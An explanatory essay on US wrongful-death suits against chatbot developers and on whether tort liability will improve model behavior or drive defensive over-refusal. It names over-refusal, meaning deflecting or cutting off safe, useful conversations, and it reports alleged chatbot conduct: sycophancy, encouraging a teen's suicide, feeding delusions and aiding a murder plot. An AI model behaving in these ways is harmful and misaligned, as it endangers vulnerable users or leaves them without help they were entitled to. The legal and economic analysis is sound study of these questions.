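# Tort liability for chatbot deaths: better model behavior or defensive over-refusal

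## The lawsuits and the two predictions about their effect

Since October 2024, families in the United States have sued AI chatbot companies over the deaths of relatives who had long and often intimate conversations with the software. The two best-known cases are *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which concerns a 14-year-old boy in Florida, and *Raine v. OpenAI*, which concerns a 16-year-old boy in California. Both are tort suits, in which a plaintiff asks a court to make a defendant pay damages for wrongfully causing harm. Damages compensate the family and also give the defendant and similar companies a reason to behave differently, but people who follow these cases disagree about how the companies will change. Some expect developers (the companies that train or operate chatbots) to build models that treat distressed users better. Others expect more refusals, hotline messages, disclaimers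 and documentation, with little change to the models themselves.

### How a chatbot comes to behave as it does

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. This first stage of training gives the model knowledge and fluency but no consistent way of dealing with people. Developers then train it on example conversations and ratings of its replies. Each round adjusts the model's billions of numerical parameters to favor the kinds of replies that scored well. This gives the model a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, including ones nobody at the company thought of. Its reply to a grieving teenager, for example, comes from this disposition, not from code written for that situation. Mistakes in training can also affect the model's behavior across situations. If raters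 prefer replies that agree with them, the model may become sycophantic, meaning that it flatters and affirms users whatever they say.

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request. Developers sensibly train models to refuse some requests. Over-refusal means declining, deflecting or cutting short a request that the model could have answered safely and usefully, such as a novelist's question about how a character might mourn a brother's suicide.

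An external guardrail operates outside the model. It can be a classifier (a separate program that scores messages for signs of self-harm and blocks or replaces the reply when the score is high), a router that hands the conversation to another model, or a hard-coded rule. Switching the guardrail off does not change the model's own behavior. Part of the Raine family's complaint concerns this sort of guardrail. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents allege that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm.

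### What the plaintiffs claim

Most of the suits combine the same few legal theories. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must show that the developer owed the user a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonable company would have, and thereby caused the harm. Strict product liability requires a defect in the product but no proof of carelessness. In a design defect claim, the plaintiff argues that the design was unreasonably dangerous, usually because it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or because its dangers outweighed its benefits when a safer design was feasible. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the maker gave no adequate notice of a danger it knew or should have known about. A wrongful death claim is for the family's own loss, and a survival action pursues the claims that the dead person could have brought. In their *Complaint* (2025), the Raines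 plead design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, and add wrongful death, a survival action and a breach of California's unfair competition law.

Nearly all of these cases face two difficulties. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a University of Minnesota law journal piece, it is unclear whether strict liability covers language models, because the doctrine applies to products and courts have typically treated software as a service. The piece adds that the negligence and wrongful death claims will probably depend on causation and the facts of each case. Causation is hard to prove in a suicide case because courts have often treated a person's decision to end their life as breaking the causal chain between the defendant's conduct and the death.

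Developers can also argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, or at least the user's right to receive it. They may invoke Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from claims over content that other people post, although it is harder to apply when the developer's own model generates the words.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months on Character.AI, an app where users talk with chatbots that play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in federal court in Florida that October. The defendants were Character Technologies, which runs the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google, which she alleged helped develop the technology. Tech Policy Press's litigation tracker lists strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade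 practices among her claims, and an allegation that the company deliberately targeted minors.

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before any evidence came in. A judge ruling on such a motion assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go forward. She allowed the wrongful death, negligence and product liability claims but dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and the claims against Google's parent company, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025).

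National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that Conway treated the app as a product because Garcia's allegations concerned particular design features. Cheddar quoted her as "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbots' output is speech, though she accepted that the company could assert its users' free-speech right to receive it. In July 2025 the court declined to clear the way for an immediate appeal.

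Garcia also gave written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025 (Garcia, 2025). The parties to her suit and four related suits settled in principle in January 2026 and did not disclose the terms. No court found that Character.AI caused Setzer's death or that its design was defective. Later plaintiffs can cite a ruling that claims of this type can survive a motion to dismiss, but it came from a single trial judge and does not bind other courts.

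### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, at 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on August 26, 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son and advised him on how to end his life. Their lawyers said they would prove that OpenAI rushed the chatbot to market for the sake of billions of dollars (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*).

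OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It said the full chat history shows that Raine had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI also objected that the complaint quoted selectively from the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal.

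The figure of 100 referrals comes from a defendant's court filing, and no judge or jury has tested it. Even if accurate, it can support either side. OpenAI treats it as evidence that the safeguards worked. A plaintiff could answer that a product that gives out a hotline number a hundred times, and continues the conversation each time, has a fault that hotline numbers do not fix. Much of the disagreement about what these lawsuits will achieve is about which reading courts will accept.

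### The coordinated proceeding, the states and the newest suits

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The central allegation is that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative (Fortune, 2025). The plaintiffs' lawyers, from the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, then asked California to coordinate those seven cases and *Raine* before a single judge. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the cases, opposed it.

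Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted the petition for coordination on February 3, 2026 (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). The order covers twelve cases under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP No. 5431. It also halted all challenges to the complaints until a coordination trial judge took over, which helps explain why the legal questions have moved so slowly.

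In August 2026 that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' leadership team of four co-lead counsel, one liaison counsel and a six-member steering committee, and warned them against "undue disagreement or delay" (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Microsoft is now a defendant alongside OpenAI.

The proceeding had grown to 33 suits by December 1, 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it a software-based service in its filings, and if the court accepts that label, it would remove the strict liability claims from the case. Schulman does not appear to have ruled on this yet, and the coordinated cases appear to have no trial date or verdict. Also on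 December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

OpenAI has lost one early motion in another case. After a murder-suicide, the estates of the two people who died sued separately, one in state court and one in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal suit in favor of the state one. In April 2026 Seeborg refused and, Courthouse News reported, accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law. His decision concerned which court should hear the dispute and did not address the merits.

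State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and on October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits that share the same counsel and long identical passages. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents above all, by assuring them that its products were safe when they were harmful. A secondary charge concerns the collection of children's data. These suits may affect OpenAI differently from the families' suits, because a company can respond to a charge of false assurance either by making its product safer or by promising less.

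On the day of the eight state suits, Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more private suits in San Francisco. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that persuaded him life was suffering. Two others come from Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say months of conversation left them with psychosis from which they are now recovering (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

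The lawsuits also extend well beyond suicide. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026) covers a suit by the family of a Seattle woman who, they allege, died after ChatGPT gave her advice about seizure medication. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reported a November suit against OpenAI alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband, then helped her plan to kill him. In a Florida case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the claims, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman intended.

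### Two predictions

The plaintiffs' lawyers make the first prediction. The Social Media Victims Law Center says it aims to use product liability to "force tech companies to elevate consumer safety" and design safer products. After Conway's ruling, Tech Justice Law wrote in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the decision sent AI companies a clear signal.

The reasoning behind this is strong. Only the developer can change how a model behaves. Parents cannot inspect it, and few 16-year-olds can judge whether its sympathy is doing them good. A developer that profits from long conversations has little financial reason to change them while the family bears the loss from a death, and damages shift part of that loss to the developer. The faults that plaintiffs allege are also largely dispositions of the model. Their petition for coordination lists heightened sycophancy, human-like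 displays of empathy and a persistent pull toward further conversation, and a disclaimer removes none of these. A filter would also struggle, because the harm may build up over weeks of messages that look innocuous one at a time. A developer that patches the phrases from one complaint can expect different ones in the next. On this argument, a model that responds well to people in distress is the cheapest lasting protection against lawsuits, and self-interest will lead companies to build it.

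Supporters add that, besides threatening damages, a lawsuit gives the other side access to internal documents and attracts attention. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* reports that after the Raine filing, Matthew Raine testified in the Senate, the attorneys general of Delaware and California wrote to OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission issued orders to seven technology companies. The center is an advocate in this field, and the order of events does not show that the lawsuit caused all of them.

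Opponents of the suits first warned of broader harm. Lawyers for the *Garcia* defendants spoke of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, said plaintiffs' lawyers could drive the industry to extinction, and the free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, criticized Conway for treating the First Amendment cursorily. More than two years after Garcia sued, the industry still exists. The narrower prediction, that developers will stay in business but become defensive, is much harder to dismiss.

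The prediction of over-refusal assumes that a chatbot's attempts to help are more likely to lead to lawsuits than its refusals. When a person in despair writes to a chatbot, the model may stay in the conversation and try to help. If the person later dies, the transcript becomes an exhibit, and a lawyer can find a bad sentence somewhere in several thousand. If the model instead gives the number of the 988 crisis line and declines to say more, the developer can point to the referral even if the person dies. If the person closes the app feeling more alone and never tells anyone, there is no lawsuit. Because engaging badly can cost a company a great deal and withdrawing wrongly costs it almost nothing, its legal department will favor withdrawal even where that does users more harm.

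Problems of proof have the same effect. A company can much more easily show a jury that a classifier fired, a warning appeared or a safety committee met than show what disposition its model has. National Law Review suggests that language models may fit poorly with the usual design-defect analysis because no specific piece of programming produces a given reply. It cites a 2025 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level" why a model makes the choices it does. OpenAI's reliance in *Raine* on its count of referrals is an early sign of which evidence defendants find useful.

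Which prediction is right therefore depends heavily on what evidence courts can see. Developers will pay for bad dispositions if plaintiffs' experts can test a model and show a jury how it treats people in crisis, and how a differently trained model would have treated them. If the trials focus on whether a banner appeared, developers will pay for missing banners instead. The coordinated cases have not reached trial, so nobody yet knows which kind of evidence will decide them.

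### Four kinds of response

A developer facing these suits can respond in four ways, and it can combine them.

| Response | What the developer changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed dispositions | The model, through training | The model picks up on despair in a long conversation, stops agreeing with it and helps the user reach someone |
| External guardrails | Software around the model | A classifier blocks a reply or ends the conversation |
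| Access restrictions | Who may use the product or a feature | An age check that keeps minors out of open-ended chat |
| Warnings and paperwork | What the developer tells users and keeps on record | A disclaimer, new terms of use, a written safety policy |

The training in the first row can also change a model's dispositions for the worse. For example, a developer could teach its model to shut down any conversation that mentions death, which would build over-refusal into the model itself. The first prediction is about deeper alignment, which includes only changes in dispositions that make the model respond well to people in distress. A crisis redirect, meaning a message that points the user to a hotline or emergency service, belongs in the first row if the model learned to give it and in the second if a rule inserts it.

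A defensive measure is one that a company takes mainly to lower its legal exposure, but it can still save lives. Keeping minors off a product might prevent more deaths than any retraining, and some plaintiffs want that. Charbel Habib, Mathias's father, asked in Tech Justice Law's announcement what purpose there is in a chatbot "engaging with children". A parent with that view could count an age check as a complete success, even though it doesn't change how the model tends to behave.

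The first prediction would gain support if a model released after the suits, tested with its guardrails switched off, responded better to distressed users than its predecessors did, without refusing more harmless requests. The improvement should appear in long conversations as well as single messages, and when users hint at their distress in words that no complaint has quoted. The second prediction would gain support if the model without guardrails performed about as before while developers added classifiers, age checks and disclaimers around it, or if refusals rose on safe questions about grief, medication or suicide in fiction. It would also gain support if the model handled the exact phrases from the Raine transcripts well but failed on a paraphrase.

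Both predictions could come true, at the same company or at different ones. An improvement supports the first prediction only if the lawsuits caused it, and the companies are unlikely to help establish that. OpenAI wrote in its statement on the Raine case that it would keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". Dated training records and internal messages could show whether that is true, and plaintiffs may obtain them in discovery if the cases get that far.

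## What the economics of liability predicts

Each prediction depends on what developers will find cheapest once families can sue them. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, mostly for drivers, factories and drug makers, and they share a standard theory that clearly predicts how much care a company will take. The simplest version of the theory leaves out the details that determine whether that care goes into a model's dispositions or into a hotline banner, and the dispute over chatbots is largely about those details.

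### How damages lead to care

In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell considers a party, such as a company, whose activity may injure a stranger. The company spends x on care, and an accident that does harm worth h happens with probability p(x). More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The efficient level of care minimizes the total cost to society, x + p(x)h, which is the spending on care plus the expected harm.

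Suppose another $1m of safety work would cut the chance of a $10m loss by 20 percentage points. The work would save $2m of expected harm, so it is worth doing. If the next $1m would cut the chance by only 5 points, it would save $500,000 and is not worth doing. A company should stop spending on precaution when another dollar would save less than a dollar of expected harm.

A company that never pays for the harm has no financial reason to take the efficient level of care. Liability gives it one, and the two main legal rules do this differently. Under strict liability, the company pays h whenever it causes an accident. Its costs are then x + p(x)h, the same as society's, so it chooses the efficient level of care out of self-interest. Under negligence, the company pays only if its care fell short of the court's standard, known as due care. If the court sets that standard at the efficient level,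 the company will meet it exactly, because spending less would expose it to the whole expected loss and spending more would gain it nothing.

In the simple case, negligence and strict liability produce the same care. They differ when a court cannot see everything the company does. Under negligence, the court must determine the right level of care and compare the company's conduct with it. A precaution the court cannot observe stays out of that standard, so the company has no legal reason to take it. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Under strict liability, the court needs to observe only the harm, and a driver who pays for every crash has a reason to check the mirror even if no court can observe it. In a later paper, Shavell (2024) treats this as a main advantage of strict liability, which encourages every kind of care and "not just the subset of precautions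 that courts can effectively police".

A lawyer can show a jury a crisis redirect much more easily than a chatbot's disposition. The theory therefore predicts that under negligence developers will spend on what a court can check, and that under strict liability they will spend on whatever prevents the largest number of successful suits. This makes it more important whether the coordinated proceeding will treat ChatGPT as a product, which is still undecided. The two rules may differ less in practice than in theory, because weighing a design's dangers against its benefits is much like judging whether a developer was careless.

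### How much conversation a developer offers

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, also considered how often a company engages in an activity. Accidents still happen when a company takes due care, so each additional round of the activity adds expected harm. Under strict liability the company pays for that harm, so it stops when another round is worth less than the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under negligence a company that takes due care isn't liable for the harm, so it counts only the cost of care and continues past the efficient point.

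For a chatbot, the activity is conversation with people in distress, and refusing reduces it. Under a negligence standard, a developer that takes due care can offer as many of these conversations as users want without being liable. Under strict liability, the developer also pays for deaths that no amount of care would have prevented, so it will offer fewer.

In Shavell's theory this cut is a good thing, because he assumes that the party engaging in the activity receives all the benefit. That assumption is about right for a driver who enjoys a trip, but it fits a chatbot poorly. The developer receives a subscription fee or nothing, while most of the benefit of a conversation that helps somebody through a bad night goes to that person and their family. A company that pays for all the harm from an activity and collects only part of the benefit will do too little of it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier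 of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) gives this as a reason to govern AI mainly through negligence, which he considers more sensitive to benefits to people other than the developer.

### Deaths that lead to suits and deaths that do not

The worry about over-refusal is a stronger version of the same problem. A developer may have to pay for a death that follows a conversation, but nobody pays it when a good conversation prevents a death, and usually nobody can identify the person who lived. A developer whose chatbot helped many suicidal people and harmed a few would therefore face only the lawsuits over those few.

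Deaths that follow a chatbot's refusal seldom reach a court, and Shavell's account of lawsuits suggests that companies may therefore do too little to prevent them. Victims sue when they expect to recover more than the suit costs them, without considering how much harm the suit would deter. In one of his examples, the harm is 100 and a suit costs the victim 200. A precaution costing 1 would cut the chance of harm from certainty to 1 percent. Because nobody sues, the company skips the precaution and society loses 100. The threat of a suit would have reduced the expected loss to 4, including the precaution and legal costs. A family that would have to prove what a better reply could have achieved is in a similar position.

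*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial covering more than 10,000 hospital outpatient visits in China, in which randomly chosen patients had access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot added a caution 87.6 percent of the time when it mentioned antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5 percent of the time when it mentioned them. The researchers attribute the difference to liability. Bad advice about a drug could lead to a suit against the developer, while the patient and the health system pay for an unnecessary test.

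The advice also affected care. Among patients offered the chatbot, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from a base of 87 percent, and the share who had a test rose by 2.7 points from 23 percent, even though only 17 percent of them used the chatbot. But the trial varied access to the chatbot, not the developer's legal exposure, so it cannot show that liability caused the caution, especially since sensible doctors also warn about antibiotics. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior, which Chen and colleagues cite, are better evidence of motive because they listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among their objectives.

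### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a developer's chatbot responds badly to despair, and the developer expects two lawsuits over the coming year, each costing $10m. It can leave the model alone and pay $20m. It can have the chatbot refuse every conversation about despair, which ends the lawsuits but drives away customers worth $12m. Or it can improve the model, which costs $8m and cuts the expected number of lawsuits from two to one half, for an expected total of $13m.

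| Case | Leave alone | Refuse | Improve | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $20m | $12m | $13m | Refuse |
| Refusing loses $30m of revenue | $20m | $30m | $13m | Improve |
| Refusing brings one expected suit | $20m | $22m | $13m | Improve |
| Each suit costs $7m | $14m | $12m | $11.5m | Improve |
| Each suit costs $5m | $10m | $12m | $10.5m | Leave alone |

With the starting figures, the developer refuses because refusing costs $1m less than improving the model, even though liability has made improvement far cheaper than doing nothing. Small changes reverse this result. The developer would improve the model instead if refusing cost more than $13m in revenue, or if refusing itself led to more than 0.1 expected lawsuits.

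The developer leaves the model unchanged if damages are below about $5.3m a suit, improves it if they are between there and $8m, and makes it refuse if they are above $8m. Raising damages further only makes refusal more attractive, because an improved model still brings some suits while one that refuses brings none. A rise from $5m to $7m therefore produces the improvement that plaintiffs' lawyers hope for, but a rise from $7m to $10m produces the refusal that their critics fear. If a bad refusal can also bring a suit, the $8m limit disappears, and larger damages always favor improvement over refusal.

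The example covers only one year, which biases it against improvement. Part of the $8m may be a one-time cost, while the revenue lost by refusing recurs every year. If the developer never had to repeat the work, improvement would cost $18m over two years, against $24m for refusing. But developers replace their models often and have to check each new one again.

The developer's accounts also omit the harm that refusing does to users. Suppose refusing leads to the death of one person whom the improved model would have helped, and that this loss is again valued at $10m. Refusing then costs society at least $22m, but the developer still records only $12m.

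### Recent formal models

Three recent formal models come near this problem, though none of them covers a chatbot talking to someone in despair.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The supplier and the firms can each pay for additional safety training, and the firms bear the cost of accidents. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little because it does not collect the full value its safety work creates for others. The results are similar when the supplier is also liable. Strict safety rules raise investment but lower profits, and could drive the supplier out of the market.

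Over-refusal cannot arise in this model because Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes the product less useful. He also counts refusing to give unqualified advice among the things safety training improves. The assumption suits his purpose of studying the amount of investment, but it removes the choice between better behavior and over-refusal, which matters most in the chatbot cases.

*AI Bias Liability* includes the possibility of withdrawal. In its model, an AI firm decides how good to make medical software that works less well for one group of patients, and doctors, who may be liable for relying on it, then decide when to use it. As liability rises, doctors at first use the software less for the affected group. Beyond some point the firm finds it worthwhile to improve the software, and use rises again. The worked example has the opposite order, with improvement at moderate damages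 and withdrawal at high ones. The difference probably depends on who withdraws. The software firm loses sales when doctors stop using its product, so it has a strong reason to win them back, while a developer that refuses a narrow set of conversations keeps most of its customers.

Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, considers AI that acts as a doctor and focuses on the record that courts later see: the logs, warnings, instructions and outcomes. If the record separates the AI's errors from the patient's own choices and the natural course of the disease, liability for those errors works as standard theory predicts. If the record blurs them together, there may be no rule that achieves the best result. Chan also examines what he calls algorithmic defensive design, in which a developer shapes its product with the future record in mind. A crisis redirect is an obvious candidate,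 since it leaves a dated entry in the log. The record in a suicide case blurs causes in the way Chan describes, because even a complete transcript cannot separate the chatbot's contribution from an illness that may have been there for years.

### The case for liability

Gabriel Weil of Touro University is the legal scholar best known for arguing that tort law should govern AI. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he presents liability as perhaps the best tool available, because it can adapt to new technology without new legislation and because companies owe more when they create more danger. Regulators would have to decide in advance what a safe chatbot looks like, while a court can wait until someone is hurt and order the developer to pay damages. The developer then has a reason to use what it knows about its own model to prevent the next case.

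Weil's 2024 article *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes strict liability for the most dangerous systems, and punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of something much worse. Weil reasons that no company could pay for a catastrophe after the event, so courts must collect for the risk earlier. Damages also fall short for chatbot deaths, though less severely. If only one in four of the deaths to which a chatbot contributes leads to a payment, damages in each paid case would have to be four times the loss for the developer to bear the full amount.

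But the multiplier applies only to deaths that reach a court, and those are mostly deaths that followed a conversation. With the worked example's starting figures, the developer already does better by refusing, and quadrupling the damages makes that advantage much larger. Weil's remedy for weak deterrence works for chatbots only if courts also hold developers responsible for harmful refusals, or if refusing loses them a great deal of business.

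Ramakrishnan makes a more qualified case. He wants courts to use ordinary negligence, adapted to AI in two ways. First, developers would owe a duty of care when a model causes emotional or economic injury by behaving in a way that would be serious wrongdoing in a person. Second, when a model behaves like that, or plainly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect, the family could take its case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. The second change bears directly on the mirror problem because it would center the case on the model's behavior and make the developer's written safety policies less useful as a defense.

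Ramakrishnan also points out that even under better legal rules, the threat of suits would discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. If a team tests how its model treats suicidal users and gets bad results, a jury may see those results. Deeper alignment requires such tests, because developers can't train out a fault they haven't looked for. They can install a blanket refusal without any testing. He concludes that in addition to liability, AI urgently needs regulation in advance, with government or credibly neutral experts checking that developers investigate risks.

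Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, puts more trust in product liability. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), written with medical devices in mind, she argues that lawsuits reveal information about products already in use, which regulators can then act on.

When the Raines sued, Dean Ball, a policy writer who has often attacked the American tort system, called the case "the tort system working as designed" in Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*. He found no mention of sycophancy in the European Union's AI Act or the AI bills of Colorado and California. It came to legal attention through a family's complaint instead. Ball still thinks that unchecked tort suits could crush the American AI industry, and wants legislation to guide judges. European writers have been more hopeful about the effect on design. Verfassungsblog's *Chatbots, Teens, and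 the Lure of AI Sirens* (2025) predicts that a ruling recognizing product liability for dangerous conversation patterns would steer developers toward their users' well-being, although it calls the outcome of such claims highly uncertain.

### The case for a shield

*Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, by Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, and her student Ray Yeh, argues for the opposite policy. Miers and Yeh write that more than a million people a week use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and they cite surveys in which many users say it helped. Many of these people will not call a crisis line or see a therapist, because of stigma, the risk to their jobs or the fear that someone will send the police. A developer cannot prevent every suicide, so if it may have to pay whenever a death follows a conversation, it will give out the 988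 number at the first sign of distress or end the conversation, and it will stop investing in anything better. Miers and Yeh are mainly objecting to legislation, but lawsuits would create the same incentive. They want lawmakers to consider a liability shield modeled on Section 230.

Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* compares chatbot developers to Prodigy, an online service sued over a user's post. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a New York court held the service responsible for the post partly because it moderated its message boards, so a service that didn't moderate would have been legally safer. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which let services moderate without becoming liable for what remained. On this view, a chatbot developer that tries to help suicidal users now invites lawsuits it could avoid by keeping its chatbot out of those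 conversations.

The comparison fits the choice between engaging and refusing quite well, but it fits less well elsewhere because Prodigy did not write the posts. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* calls it unsettled whether Section 230 already covers chatbot output, though the organization thinks it does not. Doing nothing also doesn't protect a developer the way never moderating protected a service. In the worked example, leaving a bad model alone is the most expensive choice.

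Techdirt argues that a developer can hardly be expected to know which of a million conversations will end in a death. It reports that about half of the people who die by suicide denied any suicidal intent to their doctors in the preceding weeks, and that specialists admit they often cannot predict a suicide even among their own patients.

How much this matters depends on the legal rule. A negligence case asks whether the developer took reasonable care, and a therapist can take reasonable care without foreseeing which patients will die. The argument is also weaker when the user has stated his intention outright. According to Verfassungsblog's account of the Raine case, OpenAI's logs tracked 213 references to suicide. The argument is stronger under strict liability. If the developer has to pay for deaths that no better reply would have prevented, each conversation with a person in distress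 adds an expected liability cost that care cannot reduce. In the worked example, improving the model costs less than refusing only if it cuts expected suits from two to fewer than 0.4. If deaths are so unpredictable that good training cuts expected suits only to 1.5, improving the model costs $23m, and the developer refuses instead.

### Replies to Miers and Yeh

Competition may discourage over-refusal, because users can leave an unhelpful chatbot for a more helpful one. The $30m row of the table represents this case. Tsoy's finding about competition gives the argument some support, but its force depends on how much business a developer loses by refusing. Somebody who uses a chatbot for homework and spreadsheets may put up with a canned message about suicide, and people in crisis may account for a small share of revenue. Commercial pressure can also work against safety. The plaintiffs' central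 complaint is that flattery kept users talking, and a company that fears losing customers may be slow to train the flattery out.

Another reply is that a shield removes the reason to improve. With no suits, the developer leaves the model alone, because that costs nothing, while refusing costs $12m and improving costs $8m. Miers and Yeh could answer that reputation and good intentions would still lead companies to improve their models, and perhaps they would. But reputation was already at stake when OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model at the center of most of the suits.

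A conditional shield avoids this problem. If only developers that have improved their models receive protection, leaving the model alone still costs $20m, refusing costs $12m and improving costs $8m, so improving is cheapest. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a similar incentive, in which developers that join a system of private oversight receive a safe harbor from tort suits over users' misuse of a model. Under a weaker version, courts would presume that a qualifying developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The effect of either version depends on what developers must do to qualify. They will work on how their models respond in long, difficult conversations if they have to demonstrate those responses, but if showing a hotline message is enough, they will add hotline messages instead.

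Clearer duties could also help without any shield. A developer that does not know where a court will draw the line has a reason to stay well inside it, and refusing is an easy way to do that. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, argues that a duty on AI companies to protect or warn would make the law clearer. The title refers to the California case that required therapists to protect people whom their patients threatened. Miers and Yeh would object to such a duty if it led companies to report users, since the fear of being reported already keeps people from seeking help.

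The counterargument that most changes the liability calculation is that an unhelpful deflection can itself breach a duty of care. *Defensive AI* (Gringras, 2026) makes this argument about medical questions. American law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, but a person who starts to help must do so with reasonable care and can be liable if the attempt increases the danger. Gringras cites *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros.* (1935), in which department store staff moved a sick woman to the store's infirmary, where she died six hours later. The store had owed her no medical care, but by moving her out of sight it had cut her off from anyone who might have called an ambulance. He argues that a chatbot does the same when it gives a vague, reassuring answer to someone with dangerous symptoms. He adds that plaintiffs could easily show a better design, because the same models give a fuller answer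 to a user who claims to be a physician.

The argument is untried for chatbots, and it covers some refusals better than others. False reassurance can leave a person worse off than silence. A message that gives the 988 number and ends the conversation is harder to attack, because it points to real help and a jury may well think the developer did the responsible thing. Gringras's most useful evidence is that physicians receive fuller answers, and this may have no counterpart in a conversation about despair.

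Miers does not think refusal is legally safe. In Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots*, she considers a user who asks about drug use and concludes that developers have no good options, because a bad answer, a refusal and a generic referral could each become the basis for a suit. A reply in the comments, apparently hers, calls a suit over disengagement "probably a losing argument" but one that might survive long enough to force a settlement. If she is right about settlements, the prediction that developers will retreat into refusal is weaker, because a tenth of an expected suit was enough to reverse the choice in the worked example. She acknowledges that Google and OpenAI have so far kept improving their models, but says this could change as litigation increases.

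In *Raine*, crisis referrals and refusals did not keep OpenAI out of court. According to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, OpenAI's answer to the complaint states that ChatGPT repeatedly refused many of Adam Raine's queries about self-harm, in addition to making the referrals. But the Raines are suing over what ChatGPT said when it did engage. A family whose relative received only refusals would have a much weaker case, and developers presumably know this.

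### Insurance and companies that cannot pay

Shavell shows that liability insurance need not weaken a company's incentive to take care, even though it shifts the cost of lawsuits to the insurer. If the insurer can observe how careful the company is, it will charge a premium equal to the expected harm, and the company will take the efficient amount of care to keep the premium down. If the insurer cannot observe care, it will usually cover only part of the loss, so that the company still has a reason to be careful.

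An insurer, like a court, can verify an age check or a classifier more easily than a model's disposition. A questionnaire can confirm the first two, but learning the disposition requires testing the model. Premiums based on questionnaires would therefore encourage external guardrails and access restrictions, while premiums based on tests could encourage deeper alignment. An insurer with many clients has more reason than a single jury to pay for good tests. If insurers exclude chatbot claims altogether, a rich developer bears the whole risk itself, as in the simple theory, but nobody outside the company checks its care in order to set a price. Some states also forbid insurance against punitive damages, so the developer would bear that part of Weil's scheme directly.

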